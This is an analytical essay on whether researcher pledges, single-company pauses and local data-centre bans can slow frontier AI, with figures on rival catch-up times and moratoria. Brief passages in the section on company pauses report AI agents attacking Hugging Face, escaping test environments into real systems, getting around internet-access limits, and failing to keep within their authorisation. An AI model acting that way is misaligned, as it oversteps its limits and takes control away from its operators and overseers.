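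Suppose that your signature has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being the one that completes a pledge, and that the pledge would delay the frontier by 90 days. The expected delay from signing is

90 days × 1/2,000 ≈ 65 minutes.

This is about six times the yearly effect of the ordinary resignation above, and you give up very little by signing unless the pledge succeeds. Even if the chance were only about 1 in 12,000, signing would have the same expected effect as a year's absence.

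Both inputs are guesses, and 90 days is probably too high. If the people who stopped had been doing 30% of the work and the others kept their pace, a 90-day halt would delay the frontier by 27 days, and your signature would be worth about 19 minutes of delay. Your signature would be worth much more if the halt led to a law.

*AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a November post on Astral Codex Ten, argues that standing employee organisations would be better than a single pledge. According to the post, American law already protects two or more workers who act together over their working conditions, even without a recognised union. Workers who strike over something else could lose this protection, but the post argues that companies would hesitate to fire dozens of employees who are hard to replace. It gives the example that if Altman told OpenAI's researchers to build a model that was harder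 to monitor because Anthropic would otherwise do it first, they could ask Anthropic's researchers to refuse as well. The post claims that deals between groups of workers get less antitrust scrutiny than deals between companies, but describes this example as possibly on the edge of what is legal.

It also warns that researchers could start to lose their leverage as early as 2027, if AI systems take over their work. A strike can slow a company only while the company needs the strikers. So anyone who expects recursive self-improvement soon has a reason to organize now, even if the evidence of danger will be clearer later.

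### Is "someone else will do it" an excuse?

Even if your refusal would delay AI by only 10 minutes, you may still wonder whether it is right to take part. Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) begins with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he doesn't.

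Glover cares mainly about consequences and is suspicious of people who refuse just to keep their own hands clean. But he thinks people who use the excuse often overlook side effects, such as the example they set. He also rejects the idea that a tiny harm counts for nothing. In his story, 100 bandits each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next time, each bandit takes one bean from each of the 100 villagers. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, yet the villagers go just as hungry. If tiny harms didn't count, the bandits could have made the theft innocent by dividing it up differently.

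The bandit story is a better reply to the researcher who says "my contribution is tiny" than to the one who says "they would replace me". In the first calculation, a researcher contributed 105 minutes of a year's progress, but leaving would slow progress by only 10 minutes because someone else would fill the job. The story shows only that we shouldn't round the 105 minutes down to zero.

Derek Parfit replies to the second excuse in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference to whether he died, but both did wrong. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act by itself harms nobody. This seems right about AI researchers if few people can do their work, since they could prevent the harm by refusing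 together. If a company could replace them all with equally good applicants, the applicants would also have to refuse to prevent the harm, and it is less clear what any one member of such a large group is obliged to do.

In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan tries to solve the problem with expected value. A butcher orders 25 more chickens whenever he has sold 25. If you buy one, there is a 24 in 25 chance that you change nothing and a 1 in 25 chance that you trigger an order for 25 more, so on average you are responsible for one chicken. The calculation about the pledge works the same way, because a signature will almost certainly not be decisive but would matter a lot if it were.

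In *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism* (2019), Mark Budolfson objects that real supply chains have slack. Shops throw food away and suppliers keep reserves, so the chance that one purchase affects production may be much smaller than 1 in 25. An AI company with thousands of applicants has slack too. For the pledge, your chance of being decisive depends heavily on how likely others are to sign. If it needs 1,000 signatures from 5,000 researchers, and each independently has a 20% chance of signing, your chance is about 1.4%, which makes your signature worth 30 hours. If each has a 15% chance, the total will probably be near 750, and your chance is less than one in a billion billion. People influence one another and nobody knows these percentages, so the true figure for an uncertain signatory lies somewhere in between, and you can't find it just by dividing one by the number of people.

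Julia Nefsky doubts that any single act has to be decisive. In *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011), a reply to Kagan, she argues that some harms may build up without any one contribution making them worse. Her later paper, *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), suggests that you can help bring about a result that doesn't depend on you, as long as it might still fail to happen because too few people help. An early signature on the pledge could count as help in this sense. The signature would be superfluous if the pledge were certain to succeed, or certain to fail whatever anyone did.

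These philosophers don't agree on a principle, but replaceability looks like a poor general excuse. It also undermines claims to credit for good results. A researcher who argues that someone else would have built the dangerous model can't justify the job by pointing to a model that cures diseases, because someone else would have built that too. A safety researcher who would do the work better than the next candidate has a stronger defence, but that defence depends on not being replaceable.

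No one yet knows how much a company slows down when many of its researchers stop work, but a real strike could settle the question. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that in late November OpenAI published figures on how its pretrained models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, had improved over time, and called on other companies to do the same. Suppose several companies did so, and a fifth of the researchers at one of them then stopped work for three months. If its progress slowed and its rivals' did not speed up, researchers acting together could delay AI. If its progress continued at the old rate, even a large group of them would be replaceable, at least for that long.

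## What happens when one company holds back?

A company that stops on its own can delay frontier AI for about as long as its nearest rival needs to catch up. The best public record of that gap is Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability from the same results.

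### How long rivals take to catch up

The gap between companies is the time from one company's record score until a different company's model scores at least as high. Models from the same company don't count, because a leader often beats its own record. On Epoch's list of record scores, nearly a year passed after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 before another company took first place. After OpenAI released the later GPT-5 Pro, it took about six weeks.

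These figures are upper bounds, because a list of records omits models that matched an old record after the leader had set a new one. Suppose OpenAI scores 100 in January and 110 in March, while Google scores 105 in April and 112 in June. Only Google's June model makes the list, so Google appears to have taken five months to match OpenAI's January score when it actually took three.

Two cases are too few to establish a trend, and a large company can still fall far behind. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 and didn't release another flagship until Gemini 4 the following autumn, although OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos had both passed it. BolNews' *Google Accelerates Gemini 4 Launch; Closes AI Gap* also reports that Google promised an update called Gemini 3.5 Pro for June and never released it. For most of a year, two companies led the public frontier instead of three, and progress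 didn't visibly slow. Google was still doing research and releasing smaller models, though, so this is only weak evidence of what would happen if it stopped.

Release dates can also hide a lead. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had still not released in early November, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. If the leader holds back its models longer than its rivals do, it is further ahead than the public scores suggest.

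Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 fits the second estimate quite well. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that, in October 2026, Anthropic said GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security holes. That was eight months after Anthropic first had a Mythos-class model, but only four months after the public could use one.

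Other comparisons put Chinese models with published weights much closer to the American leaders or much further behind them. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index in November, about two months after Astra's release, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) on Freedom Bunker, a partisan blog. The 26-point gap on Artificial Analysis's index in October suggests a much longer lag. Developers can tune a model to do well on particular tests, so the comparison that most favors a model is probably not the most informative. In any case, the company most likely to overtake an American leader during a six-week pause is another American company.

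### The pause that nobody took in 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published the 2023 open letter on 22 March, eight days after GPT-4 came out. The letter asked for a six-month pause only on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and no laboratory followed it. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months after the letter came out.

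OpenAI's lead after GPT-4 suggests that it could have paused alone, although people usually cite the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause to show that nobody will stop unless everyone does. That pause would have ended in September 2023, and no other company took Epoch's record until the following year. If its rivals had kept to their actual pace, OpenAI would probably still have been in front after the pause, and the frontier might have been delayed by up to six months without any agreement. After GPT-5 Pro, the same pause would have delayed the frontier by about six weeks, plus whatever time rivals lost by having less to learn from OpenAI.

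OpenAI might not have given up much in 2023 by promising not to start training GPT-5. Altman said that April that the company wasn't training it and wouldn't for some time, so the promise would have delayed training by less than the full six months.

Amodei says he was unconvinced by slowing down in 2023 because the models were too limited for serious study of deception, autonomous hacking or loss of control, according to La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA*. If he is right, a company would have learned the least from pausing at the time when it could most easily have done so alone.

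### Anthropic holds back Mythos

In the first major case of 2026, Anthropic delayed a release. Amodei says that the company had its Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against hacking. Before then, only a small group of organisations working on cyber defence could use them, through a programme called Project Glasswing. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi calls Mythos the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 whose developer initially gave the public no access.

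For about four months, Anthropic gave up general sales of one kind of model. It kept selling its other models, its partners used Mythos to find and fix security holes, and presumably its own researchers used it too. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is his own estimate, made while defending the company against a critic, and outsiders can't check how long the lead was.

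Holding the model back gave defenders time to fix software before attackers could buy the same tool, but it is much less clear that this delayed the capability itself. Anthropic already had the model, and its April announcement showed every rival that such a model was possible. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* also notes that an unauthorised group got access on the day of the announcement.

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse. By August, two recent graduates had published a copy trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing, and OpenAI released the original in November. Nobody could copy Mythos so cheaply. Only a handful of developers could now replace a withheld model, and they all have their own reasons to worry about releasing one.

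The other case was the first version of Claude. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held it back for roughly six months because the company wasn't sure how safe it was. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, before Claude went on sale, and set off a rush of investment. Anthropic's wait may have delayed that rush by a few months, if the public would have taken to Claude as it did to ChatGPT. Anthropic also lost the chance to be the AI company that most people had heard of.

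### OpenAI stops after its agents misbehave

After an accident in July in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. The pause covered reinforcement learning for models that OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra*. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days later.

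Anthropic's share prospectus described four models that got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. The company then suspended some of its cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

OpenAI paused work again in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. A few days later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

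Rivals kept releasing models during these weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google began rolling out Gemini 4 in October. OpenAI released a new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer than planned for a better Astra. OpenAI may have repaired the shelved model or replaced it with something else.

After two pauses and a cancelled release in about three months, OpenAI was still in second place, a few points behind Anthropic. This counts against the claim that a company will fall far behind if it stops even briefly. It is weaker evidence that a company would stop because of a general danger to the world. An agent that ignores its limits is a defective product, and selling it risks lawsuits and lost customers, so OpenAI had good commercial reasons to fix the problem whatever its rivals were doing.

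### Anthropic delays its next model

The pretraining delay is closer to what campaigners have in mind, because Anthropic says that no accident caused it. The company first disclosed it on 26 October, in the prospectus for its share sale, as a delay of "more than a month" to protect its model weights against theft. On 30 November, Amodei described what seems to be the same delay in an essay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei says that Anthropic delayed pretraining "by at least six weeks, from November to January" to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

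Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to alignment and security, with more than 100 to follow, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. If the company closed or these engineers resigned, rivals could hire them. Reassignment keeps them at Anthropic, where they stop working on more capable models but continue to work on safety.

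Anthropic continued much of its other work while it waited to start the new model. "We called for pacing, not pausing," its head of product management for research told CNBC. The company could still post-train existing models. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and sold its shares ten days later.

Google made Gemini 4 Carbon generally available on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*) and released Gemini 4 Neon eight days later. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) also lists a faster model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen. These releases can't have been a response to Anthropic's delay, because Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, had said in September that Gemini 4 was already being refined and that he wanted to release it well before the end of the year. A model takes months to build, so if Google or OpenAI did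 speed up or slow down because of Anthropic's decision, the effect would appear in their 2027 releases.

The delay's effect on the frontier depends on Anthropic's lead, which outsiders cannot measure. The frontier moves back by the full six weeks if Anthropic's next model would have been two months ahead of any other, and hardly at all if it would have come second. Amodei's description, "rarely more than a few months apart," fits both cases.

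Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to develop the next one probably delays its work very little. Safety and security work is exempt, and researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait. If Anthropic finishes a new frontier model every six weeks, as its run of unreleased models from July to October roughly suggests, the rule applies a third of the time. If the new model would have made the researchers' work 10% faster, they do in 14 days what would otherwise have taken about 12.7, so each wait delays them by little more than a day. The rule is more useful as practice for the much longer wait that Amodei wants the law to require.

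### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check when a company releases a model and who may use it, but not when it starts training one. TechTrenches points out that they never saw Anthropic's original November date and won't see the run begin in January. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, says that a data centre training a successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

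A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspects a more ordinary explanation for the delay, that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. The dates of its unreleased models are consistent with this but don't confirm it. But a company that lies in a prospectus can be sued, so even TechTrenches accepts that something was moved. Another commenter expects that an employee would speak up if the delay were fake. Embedded evaluators could settle the matter by confirming the dates, but so far they have less access than the companies promised.

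Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. Part of the rise had nothing to do with the delay, since index funds had to buy the shares that day. The prospectus had warned that pauses could cost revenue and let competitors get ahead, but investors don't seem to have regarded this one as expensive, which makes it a weaker signal to everyone else.

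Even complete access to the companies' records wouldn't show what would have happened without the pauses. Models are delayed for many reasons, as Gemini 3.5 Pro was, and six weeks is well within the usual variation. OpenAI and Anthropic also held back at overlapping times, so neither is a clean comparison for the other, and the speed of research was changing too. If OpenAI's next model is late, the cause could be Anthropic's smaller contribution, OpenAI's own pauses or an ordinary technical failure. The release dates are consistent with restraint having worked and with it having made no difference.

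### Do six weeks count for more when AI speeds up research?

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial". It might matter more than it sounds, because the companies now seem to get more done in six weeks than they used to. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they had access to internal data and held about fifteen interviews.

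METR concluded that, on tasks with clear instructions and answers, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate is based largely on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, where scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

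The table converts six weeks at each of these rates into weeks at the earlier one.

| Current rate, relative to the earlier one | Six weeks now are worth |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 7.8 weeks |
| 1.4 | 8.4 weeks |
| 2 | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 18 weeks |

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the speed-up. If the rate of research has doubled, then without AI it would be 1.2 times the old rate, and six weeks of AI-assisted research would equal ten weeks without it. In informal polls, staff said that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treats those answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). One person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

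So a company that stops for six weeks now gives up more progress than it would have two years ago, but that doesn't mean it delays AI by more than six weeks. Suppose each model helps to build the next, so that progress gets steadily faster. A company that froze everything for six weeks and then resumed would reach every later level six weeks later than planned, and the gap in capability between it and a rival that carried on would grow. Anthropic hasn't frozen everything, and the supply of chips grows while it waits, so its own delay should be somewhat shorter than six weeks.

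The effect of a pause also depends on how much rivals have sped up. If OpenAI and Google have sped up as much as Anthropic, Anthropic would fall twice as far behind during a six-week pause as it would have before. If only Anthropic has doubled its rate, it can regain the lost ground within six weeks of resuming work. METR examined only one company, so its findings don't show which case is closer to the truth. The benefit to safety also depends on how quickly people can do safety research during the pause. If AI speeds up that research less than it speeds up capabilities, companies will need longer pauses to do the same amount of safety work between one model and the next.

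Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. He also admitted that it was commercially sensitive. The redactions may slow AI a little by keeping useful methods from rivals, but a company that wanted to protect its lead would redact the same evidence.

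### Do other companies copy restraint?

The most successful example of copying is the frontier safety policy. Anthropic published one in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its *Preparedness Framework* that December, and Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish something similar. Governments had been asking for such policies, so the companies weren't only copying Anthropic, but it probably helped that Anthropic had shown what one might look like.

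Amodei thinks recruitment spreads good practices. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and Zvi quotes him as saying that those companies then become much more interested in it. Zvi worries that candidates may name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. Recruitment also spreads practices this way only while talented people want to work at Anthropic, which gives Amodei another reason to keep the company at the frontier.

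Embedded evaluators spread even faster, with OpenAI matching Anthropic's promise within days. Musk committed to much less. He said that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company that admits evaluators gives up some secrecy and accepts some inconvenience, but it doesn't fall behind. It is too early to say whether anyone will match the six-week delay or the 14-day rule, which do slow a company down.

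Policies that spread from one company to others can also weaken together. OpenAI's 2025 framework revision allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, say publicly what it was doing, and judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. Anthropic's policy had included a similar footnote since 2024. Anthropic said that its own contribution to the risk would be small in that case, and that it would also press the US government to act.

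A clause that lets a company drop its safeguards if a rival does is the reverse of a promise to stop if others stop. It could discourage a rival from dropping its safeguards, but only if the rival cares what other companies do next. A rival that doesn't care would drop them anyway, and the clause would then allow the others to follow. If every company's policy contains the clause, the least careful company near the frontier can end up setting the standard for all of them.

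Anthropic's promises have become looser over time. In 2023 it promised that by the time it had a model at risk level ASL-3, it would define the safeguards for the next level, ASL-4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company later dropped this commitment and, in May 2025, released Claude 4 Opus under ASL-3 protections without having fully defined the ASL-4 safeguards. The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic removed its pledge to pause if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

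With rivals a few weeks or months behind, a company can nearly always say that its lead isn't significant. Anthropic never publicly invoked the pledge to stop a training run, but nine months after removing it, the company delayed its next model. This is awkward for both sides of the argument, because it suggests that a written promise may matter less than its supporters hoped, but the delay was entirely at Anthropic's discretion and the company can end it whenever it chooses. After reading the prospectus in October, thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic would take no steps alone to limit its pace, apart from embedded evaluators, and that its business plan depended on having AI improve AI.

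Outside scrutiny has improved. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's 2023 policy contained a firmer promise, but no outsider then had this much access to check whether the company was keeping it. Outside evaluators still can't make the company stop if they find that a model has crossed a threshold.

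### Who takes over refused military work

Military contracts give the clearest examples of one company replacing another. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used the company's AI to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire the following year. Palantir and other companies took over the work, and Maven grew into a much larger programme. Google had also promised not to build AI for weapons, but it removed that promise from its principles in February 2025.

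In February 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to allow any lawful use of Claude, because it wanted to keep its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government began removing Anthropic's products from its systems. Within about a day, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, which shows how quickly a competitor can replace a company that holds back. However, OpenAI said that its agreement contained similar limits. If those limits hold, Anthropic may have influenced the terms even though it lost the contract.

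These refusals probably make a company that stopped frontier research look easier to replace than it would be. The Pentagon knew what it wanted, had money set aside and went looking for another supplier of models that several companies had already built. If a laboratory paused its research, no customer would seek another supplier for the discoveries it would otherwise have made, and its rivals might not know what those discoveries were.

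A longer pause could settle how much one company matters, if evaluators inside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google prepared for it. Before the pause, they would record when each company expected its unreleased models to reach a particular score. The leader would then stop pretraining for six months, and the evaluators would publish the dates on which the other two reached that score. If both reached it on schedule, the pause would have gained no more time than the leader's original head start. If they were clearly late, and hadn't had accidents of their own, the leader's absence or its example would have slowed them down. If they were early, the pause would have encouraged them to race.

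## Do local data-centre bans reduce computing or move it?

A company that can't build a data centre in one town may build it in another. The share of the refused computing that reappears elsewhere is called leakage, and a ban reduces total computing only by the remainder, so at 100% leakage it has only moved the computing. Hardly anybody has measured leakage, so most people who argue about local bans are guessing at it.

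### What can move and what can't

Developers can easily move a data-centre project before construction starts. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how experienced developers do this. They hold land in several places and often withdraw a proposal before the vote, because opponents in other counties could cite a public rejection. Then they try a friendlier county, submit a different design, or choose land outside city limits, where they need fewer approvals.

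A developer that moves a project cannot take its power grid connection with it. A new connection takes seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas, so a developer that abandons a connected site may lose far more time than it spent planning the building. Some developers avoid the wait by generating their own power with gas turbines or fuel cells, but these need permits and a gas supply.

Local bans rarely affect data centres that are already running, and operators could move the installed chips if they had another building with enough power and cooling. Chips still on order go wherever there is power, as do transformers and other electrical equipment. Several big manufacturers of this equipment have sold three to four years of output in advance. If one customer drops out, the next in line gets the slot, so a ban in one county can speed up a project in another.

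A company can send the code and data for a training run over a network. The run needs a very large number of chips wired closely together, but they don't have to be near the model's users. Distance matters slightly more for answering users' questions. Light takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre, so a data centre that much further away adds about ten milliseconds to each exchange. That delay matters for share trading and some games, but chatbot users wouldn't notice it. Some customers also have to keep their data in a particular country. These constraints tie little frontier AI to a particular county.

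### The restrictions in late 2026

American local governments adopted more than 300 data-centre bans and moratoria between 2023 and June 2026, the vast majority in 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*). Most are pauses that give officials time to write standards (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). The restrictions also cluster geographically. In Indiana, at least 50 counties had restrictions in October, up from about 30 communities in July, and 32 of those counties had moratoria (Indiana Public Media, 2026, *Over half of Indiana counties now restrict data centers*).

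*More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres by 4 November, and that 46 of the results favoured tighter controls. A common measure capped electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. Such a cap would rule out a frontier training site. Google's planned data centre in Monrovia, Indiana, will draw up to 390 megawatts. In October, state regulators approved a plan to power it, while other Indiana counties were voting for bans.

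States have been more hesitant. Maine's legislature voted to stop permits until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill in April because it made no exception for one popular project, as Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) explains. The bill would have been the country's first statewide ban, but it would have stopped almost no construction, because Maine had less than five megawatts of data centres planned at the time, by SemiAnalysis's count.

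New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on data centres above 20 megawatts in June. Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a narrower executive order instead. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) describes the order as a delay of up to a year for projects of 50 megawatts or more, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that it has no fixed end date. The order stops state environmental permits until officials finish a study, and it exempts data centres used mainly for purposes such as manufacturing, medical care or education.

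Texas matters much more, because developers want to build so much there. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* distinguishes two pauses in the state in 2026. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking grid connections. That day ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, stopped its first group study of large power users and stopped letting data centres of 75 megawatts or more switch on. In September Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centres. Permits resumed on 16 November, but as of 28 November there was no public sign that the grid pause had ended.

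The grid pause is unusual because it can hold up a finished building, whereas most local moratoria only stop new applications. The permit pause was less complete. Campaigners noticed in October that the state was still approving some construction permits, and the agency then shut down its automated filing system and asked for paper applications, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

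Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in March to stop data-centre construction nationwide until there is a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the same bill in the House in June. The bill would cover data centres above 20 megawatts that use high-performance server racks or liquid cooling, and any facility for developing or running AI at scale. Brookings found little support for it in either party's leadership, although Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, has since called for a national moratorium of his own.

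The Sanders bill is one of the few measures that aim at AI itself. Hochul said that "progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill", and also mentioned water and noise (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). Most local opponents have similar worries, though some also fear for their jobs or dislike the power of technology companies. Developers can address complaints about bills. Google has promised to pay all the costs of powering its Monrovia site, though critics there still expect customers to pay for some of the new transmission equipment. If promises like this satisfy enough people, many of the pauses will end with conditions, and building will continue.

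### How much building the bans have stopped

SemiAnalysis tried to compare every active restriction with the records of thousands of projects, and Tom's Hardware summarized the results in *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Areas with moratoria had about 21 gigawatts of planned data centres, but the moratoria were likely to delay only 2.3 gigawatts, including 0.8 from New York's order. SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts of data centres in the United States in 2027, and the buildings for 22 of those are already under construction.

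A moratorium delays a project only if it covers the project's land, takes effect before the developer has its permits, and lasts long enough to matter. Many fail on the first point. Michigan has 45 moratoria, but SemiAnalysis found that they would delay almost no planned capacity, and Google has a campus there on land already zoned for data processing. Boise had no applications for large data centres when it adopted its moratorium in November. TechRadar's *US counties are desperately trying to stop data centers from taking over* reports that Guilford County, North Carolina, also had no applications when it scheduled a hearing on a possible moratorium, and that the pause in Pima County, Arizona, left out both of the projects that residents were complaining about. One Pennsylvania township did delay a project, by passing its pause before the developer NorthPoint had applied for a special exception.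 This pushed local approval into the following year, though NorthPoint is still pursuing the project.

Lawsuits end some of the other bans. Hill County was the first county in Texas to adopt a moratorium, and it withdrew it two weeks later, after a developer sued for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties generally have no zoning power.

The audit is the best evidence available, but it isn't neutral or complete. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to technology companies and investors, and it left the Texas permit pause out of the total. More importantly, it looked mainly at capacity due by the end of 2027. By the firm's own account, a data centre can take more than four years from land purchase to completion, so most bans from 2026 couldn't have changed capacity in 2027 much, even if they were very effective. Their effect would come around 2029 or 2030, partly through projects that nobody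 proposed because of the bans, which an audit of existing projects can't find. Archie Hall of *The Economist*, whom SemiAnalysis quotes, also thinks this deterrence is the bigger risk to building, but guesses that it affects where data centres go more than whether they get built.

### Shortages of power and equipment

Data centres are often late for reasons unrelated to local opposition. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that the research firm Sightline found over a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late, but had recorded only nine cancellations. Sightline's forecast for 2026 was much worse, as the title of Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* suggests. Only about 5 of the 12 gigawatts due in the United States that year were under construction, by Sightline's count.

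Knuhtsen and colleagues think this is badly wrong. They say satellite images show that the two largest technology companies alone are building more than 5 gigawatts. They also say their end-of-2026 forecast for data centres that the big companies build for themselves changed by about 1% in six months. Many of the supposedly cancelled projects never had land, financing or a power supply. The Texas queue shows how large this speculative capacity can be. In August it held requests for more than 474 gigawatts, about five times the most electricity Texas has ever used at once, but ERCOT put only 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier.

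A gigawatt of "cancelled" data centres may not mean any loss of computing capacity, and a real delay may have several causes. Late deliveries and slow installation delayed a 300-megawatt site in New Jersey. Weather, permits and a redesign for new chips contributed to delays at a site in Denton, Texas. SemiAnalysis doesn't blame local opposition for the delays at either site.

Opposition contributed to the delay of an Oracle campus in New Mexico, but it's hard to say how much. The campus needs its own gas-fired power. The state received about 7,155 comments on the plans, postponed its decision and ordered a hearing. Oracle then replaced the turbines with fuel cells, which pollute less but still depend on a single new pipeline. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and federal regulators opened a full review. SemiAnalysis moved its estimate for first power from 2027 to 2029.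 With spare electricity on the grid, Oracle wouldn't have needed the pipeline, and opponents would have had much less to object to.

A ban's effect also depends on whether chips or sites with power are in shorter supply. If developers have more usable sites than chips, they can respond to a refusal by putting the chips somewhere else. If sites with power are scarcer, each lost site reduces computing, at least for a while. The investment bank Morgan Stanley projects a 38-gigawatt shortfall in power for American data centres between 2026 and 2028, according to Fortune (2026). If that is roughly right, banning a data centre on a site that already has power would reduce computing much more than banning one on an empty field.

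### Singapore's pause and Johor's boom

Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences* quotes two North Carolina legislators who wrote, "If we don't build this infrastructure here, it gets built somewhere else," and suggested Virginia or overseas. The legislators gave no evidence, and no one seems to have tracked where a large group of refused American projects went. The clearest known case is in Southeast Asia.

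Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019. The country is small, with little room for solar panels or wind turbines, and data centres were using about 7% of its electricity by 2020. The pause didn't cancel earlier approvals, so Facebook continued with a data centre of about 150 megawatts that it had announced in 2018. The government ended the pause in 2022 and invited companies to compete for a small amount of new capacity. In July 2023 it awarded a total of about 80 megawatts to four applicants, when the country already had roughly 1,400 megawatts. In 2024 it promised at least 300 megawatts more.

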